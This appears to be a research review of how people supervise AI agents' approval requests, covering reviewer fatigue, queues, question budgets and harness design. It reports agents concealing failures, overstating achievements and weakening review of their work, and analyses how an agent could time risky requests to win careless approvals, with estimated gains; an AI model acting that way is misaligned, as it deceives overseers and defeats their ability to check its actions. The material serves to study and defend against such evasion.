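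These figures are peaks, so someone who ran five agents at once for a minute counts as a user of five. OpenAI's staff are also unusual because they can use the tools without limits and know them well. Supervising many agents is common at the companies that build them but still rare elsewhere.

Anthropic's report *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) gives similar figures for the company's own staff. In August 2026, the agents that employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees responded by building tools to monitor their agents. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), puts the share of work spent managing agents at 22%, up from 10%.

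The summary also reports that about 80% of the time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in the Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead reports that people caused 80% of session *delays*. That is a weaker claim, because delays could be a small part of a session. The summary's figure fits better with *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, in which Hochstein (2026), who read the report, writes that agents spend more time waiting for people than working.

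Either way, the figure is probably weak evidence about approval requests in particular, because a session also waits for a person when the agent has finished and needs a new instruction. Hochstein adds that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If a company assumes it does, its employees have a reason to answer quickly.

### Searching, asking or doing other work

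*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. The agents ask for missing information rather than permission. In the main example, a manager gives each agent a different purchase to arrange. One agent needs to know the longest acceptable delivery time, which the manager didn't mention but which may be in the records of earlier orders.

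The model divides time into short periods. In each period, an agent can search the records or do work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as comparing prices. It can also send the manager a question and keep searching or working. If it finds the answer before the manager replies, it withdraws the question. The manager is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each.

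Let *p* be the chance that the records contain the answer, and *α* the chance that a single search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, the first search has a 0.30 chance of success. If it fails, the second has a chance of 0.15 / 0.70, or 0.21. If that fails too, the third has a chance of 0.075 / 0.55, or 0.14. The chance falls because each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't in the records.

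The best policy minimizes the expected total of four penalties: for leaving a task unfinished for another period, for searching, for interrupting the person with a question, and for taking up their time with the answer. An agent with no other work left should search until it has failed a certain number of times and then ask. Suppose *p* and *α* are as above, the penalties are 1 for a period of delay, 1 for an answer and 0.1 for a search, and the person is available half the time. The agent should then ask at once if the penalty for interrupting is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after six if it is 60.

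Wang, Liu and Wang show that an agent with other work to do may do better to ask its question earlier. The table gives the expected total costs in one of their examples, where a single search settles whether the records contain the answer. There is a 50% chance that they do, an interruption costs 1, and the other costs are the same as before.

| Other work left | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
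| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period's worth | 3.60 | 3.55 |

Searching takes working time from an agent only if it has other work left, and in that case it could keep working while the person answers a question. Asking first is also worthwhile here only because the agent can withdraw the question. If it had to stop searching once it had asked, asking first would cost 4.00.

Asking first lowers the total cost by only about 1%, and it raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. If the cost of an interruption were 1.2 instead of 1, searching first would again have the lower total cost. The best time to ask can therefore depend on a fairly precise estimate of the interruption's cost to the person. The experiments on interruptions measure seconds of delay, errors and annoyance, which are hard to combine into one number.

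### Why ranking questions one by one fails

When several questions are waiting, a harness could give each one a score, perhaps for urgency, and show the person the highest first. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no score based on one task alone always gives the best order. They use an example with three tasks and a person who is always available:

| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that the agent can find the answer itself |
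|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.100 compared with 6.135. If C is also waiting, the person should answer B first, for a cost of 7.360 compared with 7.650. While the person answers B, A's agent can search, and three times out of four it succeeds, which lets the person go straight on to C. A and B are the same in both cases, so a score based on each request alone that correctly puts A first without C would wrongly put A first with C.

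Finding the best plan for many tasks at once takes too much computation, so Wang, Liu and Wang approximate it using pairs. For each pair of tasks, they calculate how much the total penalty rises when the two share a person instead of each having its own. Suppose two agents can do nothing until they get an answer, each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 for one and 1 for the other, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent agent waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds a penalty of 2. The method adds up these amounts over all pairs to estimate the future penalty of each possible plan, then picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

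They tested this on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks.

| Method | Average cost above the best possible | Average saving from using the pairwise method instead |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise method | 0.07% | n/a |
| Same calculation, ignoring the other agents | 1.24% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 30.6% |

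Most of the saving comes from choosing sensibly between searching and asking for each agent. Taking the other agents into account saves only another 1.1% with three or four tasks, but about 12% with 48. For the typical Codex user, who runs one or two agents, coordinating their questions would make almost no difference.

The simulations also used the true values of *p*, *α* and the person's availability, which a real product would have to estimate. With wrong estimates, the cost was on average less than 1% above the lowest possible, but in the worst case it was about 10% above.

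In a smaller test, agents running OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol did four purchasing tasks at a time. When searching was expensive and the person was rarely available, the pairwise method cost 11.2% less on average than having each agent ignore the others, but the saving varied widely across only ten sets of tasks. When searching was expensive but the person was always available, the two methods cost the same.

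That test simulated the person with a script that always gave the right answer, and the model assumes that every human answer is correct, however many requests the person has just handled. Overloading the person can therefore cause delays in this model but not mistakes. The method might look worse if the person became less reliable with each answer, as in Turan's fatigue model.

Approval requests also differ from the questions in the model. An agent can look up a delivery time, but it can't find permission in old records unless someone has already written a rule. When no search can help and the agents have no other work, the best order in the model puts the questions with the most harmful delays first. A harness that used this order would show an urgent but routine edit before a less urgent request to delete a database, and the reviewer might reach the deletion after a long run of easy approvals.

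### A longer queue and less checking

In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model people checking drafts written by AI. The quality of review can vary, and any error the reviewers miss comes back as extra work. The drafts wait in a queue, and the average wait is proportional to *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the share of the reviewers' time that the work takes up.

This ratio grows quickly as reviewers approach their limit. If each agent's requests take up a tenth of one person's time, the ratio is 1 with five agents, 4 with eight and 9 with nine. Going from five agents to eight would quadruple the average wait. The formula assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, but a blocked agent can't send more until it gets an answer. The real queue would probably be shorter, with more agents idle.

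Each minute spent on one draft delays everything behind it, so a longer queue makes checking more expensive. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate how a reviewer should respond. The reviewer glances at a draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks it only if that chance is above

*π*\* = *θ* / (*κK*)

Here *θ* is the cost of an hour of the reviewer's time, including the delay to other work, *κ* is how quickly checking uncovers errors, and *K* is the loss from an error that gets through. For a draft with an estimated risk of *π*, the best review length is ln(*π* / *π*\*) / *κ* hours. By then, the remaining risk has fallen to *π*\*, and further checking costs more than it saves.

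In their worked example, *κ* and *K* are both 2, and the threshold starts at 0.106. Then risky drafts become more common. They need more checking and cause more rework, so the queue grows, the reviewer's time becomes more expensive, and the threshold rises to 0.329. Putting these thresholds into the formula gives the following results:

| Estimated risk of an error | Checking time at the lower threshold | Errors caught | Checking time at the higher threshold | Errors caught |
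|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 0% | None | 0% |
| 30% | 31 min | 65% | None | 0% |
| 50% | 46 min | 79% | 13 min | 34% |
| 80% | 60 min | 87% | 27 min | 59% |

The reviewer checks each draft less thoroughly when more of the drafts are risky. Unlike the reviewer in Turan's model, this reviewer doesn't get tired, so a rest would not help. Only a shorter queue, faster checking or greater concern about errors would lower the threshold.

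The numbers are illustrative, since Bartolucci and Vivo did not fit them to data from real reviewers. The drafts in the example also take far longer to check than a typical shell command. The general result still seems plausible for approval requests, because a reviewer with six agents waiting can see the delay a slow answer causes but not the harm a careful one prevents.

According to the formula, people should still review the most dangerous requests carefully when they are busy. If a missed error would do ten times as much damage, the threshold is a tenth as high, provided the reviewer's time is equally valuable. But the rule works only if the reviewer can recognise the danger at a glance. Even with a short queue, a reviewer using it would probably approve the ordinary-looking request to send report.csv in Hossain and colleagues' example.

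### A limit on interruptions

If a long queue leads to less checking, one obvious remedy is limiting how often agents may ask. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested interruption budgets, which cap how many questions an agent can ask during a task. The researchers gave eight AI models customer-service and shopping tasks, such as finding a product for someone who hadn't mentioned a price limit. Another AI model played the customer and revealed such details only when asked.

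The study measured the burden on the customer as well as the number of questions. Each question adds one unit of burden, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. For example, asking a customer to confirm their only order is nearly worthless, but asking whether a replacement is acceptable is useful because only the customer knows. An AI model scored the questions. When human judges compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, their judgments of which took more effort matched the burden scores 75% of the time.

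Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per task. Budgets of one to three questions cut the attention cost by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the task score. Telling the agents to ask sparingly lowered the average attention cost only from 29.5 to 24.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 13.7 under a budget.

A budget doesn't ensure that an agent uses its questions well. Zhang and colleagues added a step in which the model checked each proposed question against a record of the customer's earlier answers, then sent, improved or dropped the question. This reduced the demand on attention by another 13% with little loss in the task score. Without the record, the check made the results worse.

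Question budgets would be harder to apply to approval requests. Zhang and colleagues exempted any confirmation that the company's rules required, so an agent never had to choose between saving a question and getting a necessary permission. After using up its budget, an agent continued without asking. That is reasonable when it doesn't know a minor preference, such as someone's favourite colour, but not when it is about to make a payment. A budget for approvals would need a rule for requests beyond the limit, such as blocking the action or holding it until the end of the task.

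The simulated customers could not become tired or careless either, so the study can't show whether people answer better when they get fewer questions. In Yan's experiment with real people, cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not make them refuse more overreach.

A separate question budget for each agent also does little to protect someone who runs many agents. Five agents with three questions each can still interrupt one person 15 times. A single shared budget would limit the total, but the harness would then have to choose which agents' questions to ask.

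### Short waits while an agent works

The time people spend waiting for an agent might suit approval requests, since people in Jenkins and colleagues' browser experiment were most likely to respond to a message while a page loaded. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied what people do while they wait for an agent.

The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of agents at a large technology company. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes. One had seen an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But most found the agent's running account of its work hard to follow, and one kept missing the moment the agent finished despite watching for it. Eleven sometimes switched to other work, and seven to their phones or social media, where they could lose more time than they intended.

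Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a panel next to the agent's conversation. It lists choices the agent made that the user didn't specify, such as a formula for how many dishes a party needs, and suggests ideas to explore. Users can ask it questions without affecting the agent's work. Sixteen people made short videos or built small web tools, once with the panel and once without. They waited for the agent 119 times in all, typically for a little over a minute.

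| | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Share of waiting time spent on other tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Feeling that attention was fragmented (median, out of 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Feeling involved in the agent's work (median, out of 7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand (median, out of 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The panel kept people involved, but they found the work more demanding. They welcomed the extra thinking about the task, but they also spent effort working out how a suggestion related to what the agent was doing. Suggestions about steps too far ahead were especially tiring.

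Six participants said the panel helped them notice unwanted choices while the agent was still working. This is the best sign in the study that a wait can be useful for review, but Pu and colleagues didn't count how many bad choices people caught or missed. Many participants paid more attention to the panel than to the code, so they could have overlooked anything the panel left out. The sessions were short, the tasks had no real consequences, and five people said novelty had affected their interest.

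When someone is running a single agent, a wait seems a fairly good time to request approval for something in the same task. They should still remember the instruction they just wrote, and they may have nothing else to do. But without the panel, people had left the agent's tab in nearly half of the waits. In those waits, a request would interrupt an email or a conversation with a manager, much as it would at any other time.

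Six participants said that even when they left the agent to do something else, they had to keep checking on it because it might finish, get stuck or need an answer. Pu and colleagues argue that this differs from an ordinary interruption, in which a person drops one task, deals with another and comes back. Someone who is half-watching an agent has less attention for their own task, even if no request arrives. Bailey and Konstan suspected the same of people who expected a window to appear at any moment.

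A person working with several agents may no longer have a quiet moment, because they answer the other agents while waiting for one. Four participants already worked this way, and one described "skipping between conversations". A request that arrives during such a wait concerns a different task from the one the person was just thinking about, so they have to recall the instruction for that task before they can judge the request.

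The time available for each request also shrinks as the number of agents grows. Suppose each agent works for 76 seconds between requests, the median wait without the panel, and the person does nothing but review. Hossain and colleagues' reviewers took about 33 seconds per request with the display built around consequences. At that pace, one person can keep about three agents working without a queue. Reviewers who saw only a short description took 16 seconds, which would let one person manage five or six agents, but they caught far fewer harmful requests, partly because they had less information. Nobody seems to have measured how the detection rate changes when the same person supervises one agent, then three, then six.

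## Whether an agent could time requests to get careless approvals

In most of the products Wang and colleagues surveyed, a rule in the harness triggers approval requests. But the prompt appears when the agent attempts an action that needs permission, and the agent usually chooses the order of its actions, so it influences when a risky request arrives.

Risky requests tend to come late in long tasks, so they could reach an inattentive reviewer by coincidence. Training could also give an agent a habit of asking when people tend to say yes. Or an agent could deliberately pick such a moment to get a bad request approved. These three causes could leave the same pattern in a log, but they need different remedies.

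### Risky actions that come late by coincidence

Risky requests could reach careless reviewers by coincidence if risky actions tend to come late in a session and reviewers are less careful by then. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which is some evidence that reviewers become less careful.

There is much less evidence about when risky actions occur. An agent normally writes and tests code before it publishes the code or deletes temporary files, so some dangerous steps come near the end. Others, such as installing unfamiliar packages or getting access to an account, tend to come near the beginning. Anthropic describes one long session in which its agent tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods, the units that run software on a cluster of computers. The agent had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds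 of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic does not say how many requests came before them, and one incident can't establish a pattern.

Nobody seems to have published a count of risky requests by their position in a session. Companies that make coding agents could probably produce one from their logs. If risky requests cluster near the end, retraining the agent would not help much, because the tasks themselves determine the order of the requests.

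### A habit learned from approvals

Developers often improve a model through reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when a reward follows it. This could teach an agent to ask for approval when reviewers are careless, but only if approvals raise its reward, it has some control over when it asks, and reviewers approve more readily at some times than at others. The difference in approval rates also has to be large enough to affect what the agent learns.

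Cursor's Tab model shows that training on acceptance can teach a model when to put something in front of a person. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns an average of

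0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. That works out to about the same number of accepted suggestions as before, so the model mainly cut suggestions users didn't want.

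That is a good result for code suggestions, but the reward does not depend on why someone accepts. If it were applied to approval requests, it would favour both good requests and requests sent when reviewers are inattentive.

The closest evidence about requests to people comes from Cursor's Composer, a model that works as an agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training the model on users' responses and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed through monitoring that the share of responses with edits was falling, and they changed the reward.

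So a reward can unintentionally affect when a deployed agent consults its user. But Composer learned to ask more often, and nothing suggests that it picked moments when users were tired. It also asked questions instead of taking risky actions, whereas the worry about approval requests is that a careless approval lets the risky action go ahead.

The incentive to time approval requests may be weak. Suppose reviewers behave like Anthropic's testers, who refused 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% late, and wrongly refused 3% of harmless commands early and 0.5% late. If an agent swaps an early dangerous request with a late harmless one, the dangerous request's chance of approval rises by 12 percentage points and the harmless one's falls by 2.5. In a session with 100 requests, one such swap raises the overall approval rate by about a tenth of a percentage point. Jackson and colleagues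 write that the signal in Composer's training is noisy and needs large batches of data, so an effect this small could be hard to learn. The incentive would be much stronger if a refusal ended the task and the agent lost its whole reward.

No published study seems to have trained an agent on people's answers to approval requests and then checked whether the timing of its requests changed.

### When weak approvals become training data

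In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 position paper, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe how careless review could feed back into an agent's behaviour:

1. A tired or disengaged reviewer approves requests quickly, perhaps because the agent's explanation reads well.
2. The developer treats those approvals as signs of success and trains the model on them.
3. The model learns to produce whatever gets approved, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
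4. These make careful review less likely, and the next round of approvals is weaker still.

This can happen even if the developer doesn't want tired reviewers, as long as the reward measures approval when the real goal is a correct action that someone has examined. An agent could learn to time its requests in the same way if asking at certain moments also raised approvals, though Mitchell and colleagues concentrate on how agents present their work.

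Their paper reports no experiment, but some of the steps have evidence behind them. Companies do train on users' reactions. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update made ChatGPT noticeably more inclined to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The small trial before release had looked good because its users liked the model. A company that judged an approval system by how smoothly people approved requests could miss a problem in the same way.

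An earlier experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), seemed to show that training models on human approval makes people worse at judging their work. The models were trained to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. They approved more of the models' work after the training, although it was hardly more accurate. They accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often, and wrong programs about 18 points more often.

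*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later reported serious faults in that experiment. The software had cut the stories so short that, in about 87% of cases, the model lacked the information it needed to answer. The model that assigned rewards never saw the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. When the three researchers corrected these faults and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the misleading effect disappeared. The original result is now weak evidence about ordinary training, although they reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people.

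Chandna and colleagues still think that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They distinguish ordinary users from paid annotators, whose ratings Wen and colleagues' experiment was meant to represent. They say that training on users' feedback has already caused misleading behaviour in real products. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) also found that training on simulated users' feedback could produce harmful behaviour aimed at particular targets. Users answer approval requests, often in the middle of other work, so their answers are more like user feedback than annotators' ratings.

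A developer could break the loop by leaving approvals out of the reward, but would lose a large source of easily collected data. Mitchell and colleagues would allow approvals as a training signal only if the developer checks them against an independent measure of how well people are reviewing. Later outcomes might substitute for approvals. For example, Composer's developers track whether an edit stays in the user's code, though an edit can also stay because nobody looked at it. They expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer because users will judge a finished result.

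### Deliberate timing

An agent would deliberately time a bad request only if four conditions held. It must have an aim that its user would reject, and it must be able to tell when the reviewer is likely to be careless, for example from how quickly they answer. It must also be able to postpone the action without spoiling its plan, and the better chance of approval must be worth the delay.

No published study has observed an agent timing its requests to get careless approvals. Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility in a single sentence, saying that an agent able to predict what a reviewer won't inspect might choose its plans, explanations or timing accordingly.

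The evidence for related behaviour is stronger. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools. The agents typically concealed failures, for instance by guessing a result without disclosing the guess. The LessWrong post *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that in a small share of 8,600 real coding sessions, agents seriously weakened the review of their work without permission or badly overstated what they had achieved.

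*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. Twenty-five involved both exceeding the task and some deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. METR chose the incidents partly for their interest and relied heavily on what companies had published, so the catalogue can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is.

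An agent can mislead its user by concealing a failure, but to time a request it must also track the reviewer's attention and act on it. Existing tests might not detect such timing. *DecepEval* (2026) defines deception as a false or misleading statement or action that misrepresents the situation. A truthful, complete request that arrives when the reviewer is exhausted doesn't clearly meet that definition. The scoring in METR's *June 2026 progress report* is broader and includes choosing an approach that lowers the risk of getting caught. Timing would count as such an approach, but METR doesn't score it separately.

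To test for deliberate timing more directly, researchers could give an agent a task with one questionable step that it could take at any point, and randomly vary what it can see about the reviewer's attention. If the agent tended to take that step when the reviewer seemed careless, but didn't time a harmless step the same way, coincidence could not explain the difference. Telling deliberate timing from a trained habit would be harder. The agent's written reasoning might help, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that such reasoning doesn't always reflect what drove the action.

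### How much timing could gain

The refusal rates for Anthropic's testers give a rough estimate of how much an agent could gain by timing its requests. Testers approved a dangerous command about 83% of the time early in a session and about 95% of the time after 50 or more prompts, so moving it from early to late gains 12 percentage points. An agent that ignored timing would already succeed 86.4% of the time, the average across all the testers, so waiting would gain less than nine points over that.

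The gain is small only because review was poor throughout. The table includes two hypothetical reviewers who start with higher detection rates than the testers but lose the same proportion, about 70%. The last row uses the assumptions in Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer.

| Reviewer | Detection rate early | Detection rate late | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 17% | 5% | 12 points |
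| Catches half when fresh | 50% | 15% | 35 points |
| Catches nine in ten when fresh | 90% | 26% | 64 points |
| Turan's assumed reviewer | 100% | 20% | 80 points |

Nobody knows whether fatigue would reduce good reviewers' care by the same proportion. It might affect them less, especially if they had chosen the job or expected trouble. But if review improves without protection against fatigue, an agent could gain more from timing its requests than it can now.

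A twelve-point difference could also matter more when a harmful plan needs several approvals. If a plan required ten dangerous commands and each decision was independent, all ten would be approved about 16% of the time at the early rate and about 60% at the late rate. Real decisions would not be independent, since a reviewer who approves one odd command may well approve the next.

The true gain may be smaller or larger than 12 points. Part of the fall may come from differences between testers, in which case an agent would gain less by waiting for any one of them to tire. But the estimate accounts only for the number of earlier prompts. A competing task also made people misjudge more warnings in Jenkins and colleagues' experiment, and no study has measured the two effects together.

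Automatic review reduces the gain from waiting because it doesn't tire. Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of the testers' dangerous commands. If commands also had to pass that classifier, and the testers' rates held for the dangerous ones it missed, waiting would gain only about 1.3 points. Even after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of synthetic attacks in tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety research company.

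### Letting the harness choose the moment

The most direct safeguard is for the harness to set when a person sees a request. The agent would submit the request as soon as it detected that it needed permission, and the harness would display it under a fixed rule, such as waiting for the reviewer's next breakpoint. The harness already controls when prompts appear, so this wouldn't require a new kind of system.

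The rule has to cover more than the display, because an agent that can postpone an action can still postpone the request for it. One answer is to have the agent's plan list every irreversible action it expects to take, and to review more closely any that first appear later. People may also review plans more carefully than single commands. Many late requests would be innocent, though, because an agent can't foresee everything.

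The agent also shouldn't be able to mark its own requests as urgent without some check, since that would let it control their timing again. Nor should it have unchecked access to data about the reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent could assess a user's behaviour and adapt to avoid overloading them. This might help an honest agent, but an agent seeking careless approvals would need the same information to time its requests. Keeping the data in the harness would allow the adaptation without showing the agent how tired the reviewer is.

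The drawback is delay, which is worst for requests that block the agent. Evidence that interruptions are less disruptive at breakpoints supports the display rule, but no experiment has tested whether reviewers catch more harmful actions when the agent can't choose the timing.

### Recording how long a request waited

A request could include a short record of when the action first appeared in the agent's plan, when the agent asked for approval, and how many other requests the reviewer had answered in between. A reviewer who saw that a deletion had been in the plan for three hours might wonder why the agent had waited to ask.

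The harness should write this record from its own logs, because an agent that delayed a request for a bad reason could also give a false explanation. Even then, the record would show only when the action first became visible, and the agent may have decided on it earlier without writing it down.

No one has tested showing reviewers a record of how long an agent delayed its requests. The nearest evidence comes from Hossain and colleagues, whose reviewers caught more harmful requests when they saw the relevant history. They say every claim in a summary of that history should link to evidence the reviewer can open, and the summary should mark any missing information. Their software also blocked many more harmless runs when its records were incomplete. Delays would often have innocent causes, such as a slow test, so if the record seemed to accuse the agent, reviewers would soon refuse harmless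 requests or start ignoring the record.

### Planting test requests

The harness could occasionally display a fake dangerous request to see whether the reviewer refuses it. Mitchell and colleagues call such items canaries and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of reviewer or more training. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of bags, and researchers have studied how well the results measure a screener's performance. Anthropic's study shows that the method is also technically feasible for permission prompts.

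Planted requests directly measure how often reviewers catch bad requests, which neither approval rates nor response times can do. They would also show when a reviewer's attention is lowest, so the harness could avoid sending approval requests at those times.

But the harness would need nearly 100 tests of one person to estimate a detection rate of around 50% to within ten percentage points. At one test per workday, that would take about five months. A company could get an answer sooner by combining results across a team, but it would learn less about each reviewer. More frequent tests would also be quicker, but they would interrupt people more and could lead them to assume any strange request is probably fake.

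Tests like these are also a form of workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse the data to judge employees' performance, and that people may start working to score well. A reviewer who loses pay for missing a test has a reason to refuse anything unusual, which would raise the false refusal rate.

### Checking whether risk and timing move together

Auditors could check whether the riskier of an agent's past requests arrived when reviewers were less attentive. Mitchell and colleagues propose a similar check on presentation, which would track whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. They offer this check as a new idea, and nobody has tested it yet. They also suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same.

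The check would need a lot of data, because risky requests are rare. If auditors found 10 risky requests among 1,000 early ones and 20 among 1,000 late ones, the difference could still be due to chance. With 5,000 of each and the same rates, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

Someone also has to decide which requests were risky. Turan had an AI model label 125 actions while playing three different reviewers, and the three agreed only moderately. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe, while the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Auditors whose standards differed this much could reach opposite conclusions from the same log.

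Even a clear pattern of risky requests coming late wouldn't reveal its cause, since they could also come late by coincidence. Auditors could compare sessions in which a fresh reviewer took over the same kind of task halfway through. If the work alone determined the order of the agent's actions, that order should not depend on who was reviewing.

### Saving irreversible actions for a fresh reviewer

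A harness could hold irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, until someone who hasn't been answering prompts can review them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation and shifts for people who oversee agents. They cite US limits on flight crews' duty hours as a precedent, and also cite research on how rest affects sustained attention.

They also recommend that the reviewer be someone who doesn't benefit from approval. The user who assigned a task usually wants it finished, while a colleague has less reason to hurry. But the colleague also knows less about the task, and the agent may have to wait overnight for an answer. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a deletion that can wait, but this would be a bad rule for an urgent repair.

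Waiting until a reviewer is fresh may achieve little on its own, since Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session. A break may not undo habituation, so the request would also need to look different from an ordinary prompt and include enough history for the reviewer to judge it. Holding only irreversible actions for these reviews keeps their number low, which should help preserve the reviewer's attention. In Turan's simulation, sending people fewer routine requests also made a tired reviewer harder to exploit.

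### Whether a well-meaning agent knows best when to ask

One objection is that an honest agent is best placed to choose when to ask. It has its plan and can tell which step depends on an answer, while a fixed rule in the harness might delay a question until the answer is useless.

The objection is correct that timing matters to the task. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 6,000 times on incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information at different points. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on a set of tasks that required various software tools.

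| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input, such as a data source |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that doesn't know its goal has to ask almost at once, but it can wait longer to ask where to find its data. The pattern differed in code repair, where learning about a missing constraint still helped 90% of the way through. Agents that learned about it then succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for those that never did.

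But the agents were poor at choosing when to ask. Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions freely in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. None asked within the best period for the information it lacked. The sessions covered only seven underlying tasks, and these models are now several generations old, so current agents may do better.

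The agents were also asking for information, not permission. The best moment for an agent's task may be a bad one for the reviewer, and an agent that times requests well for its task may not be able to time them well for the reviewer. The agent could state what it needs, why, and by when, and would always be free to ask earlier than the rules require. The harness could then choose the best moment for the reviewer before that deadline, and check any deadline that left no time for review. This would give a dishonest agent less control over who sees its request and when, while taking little away from an honest one.
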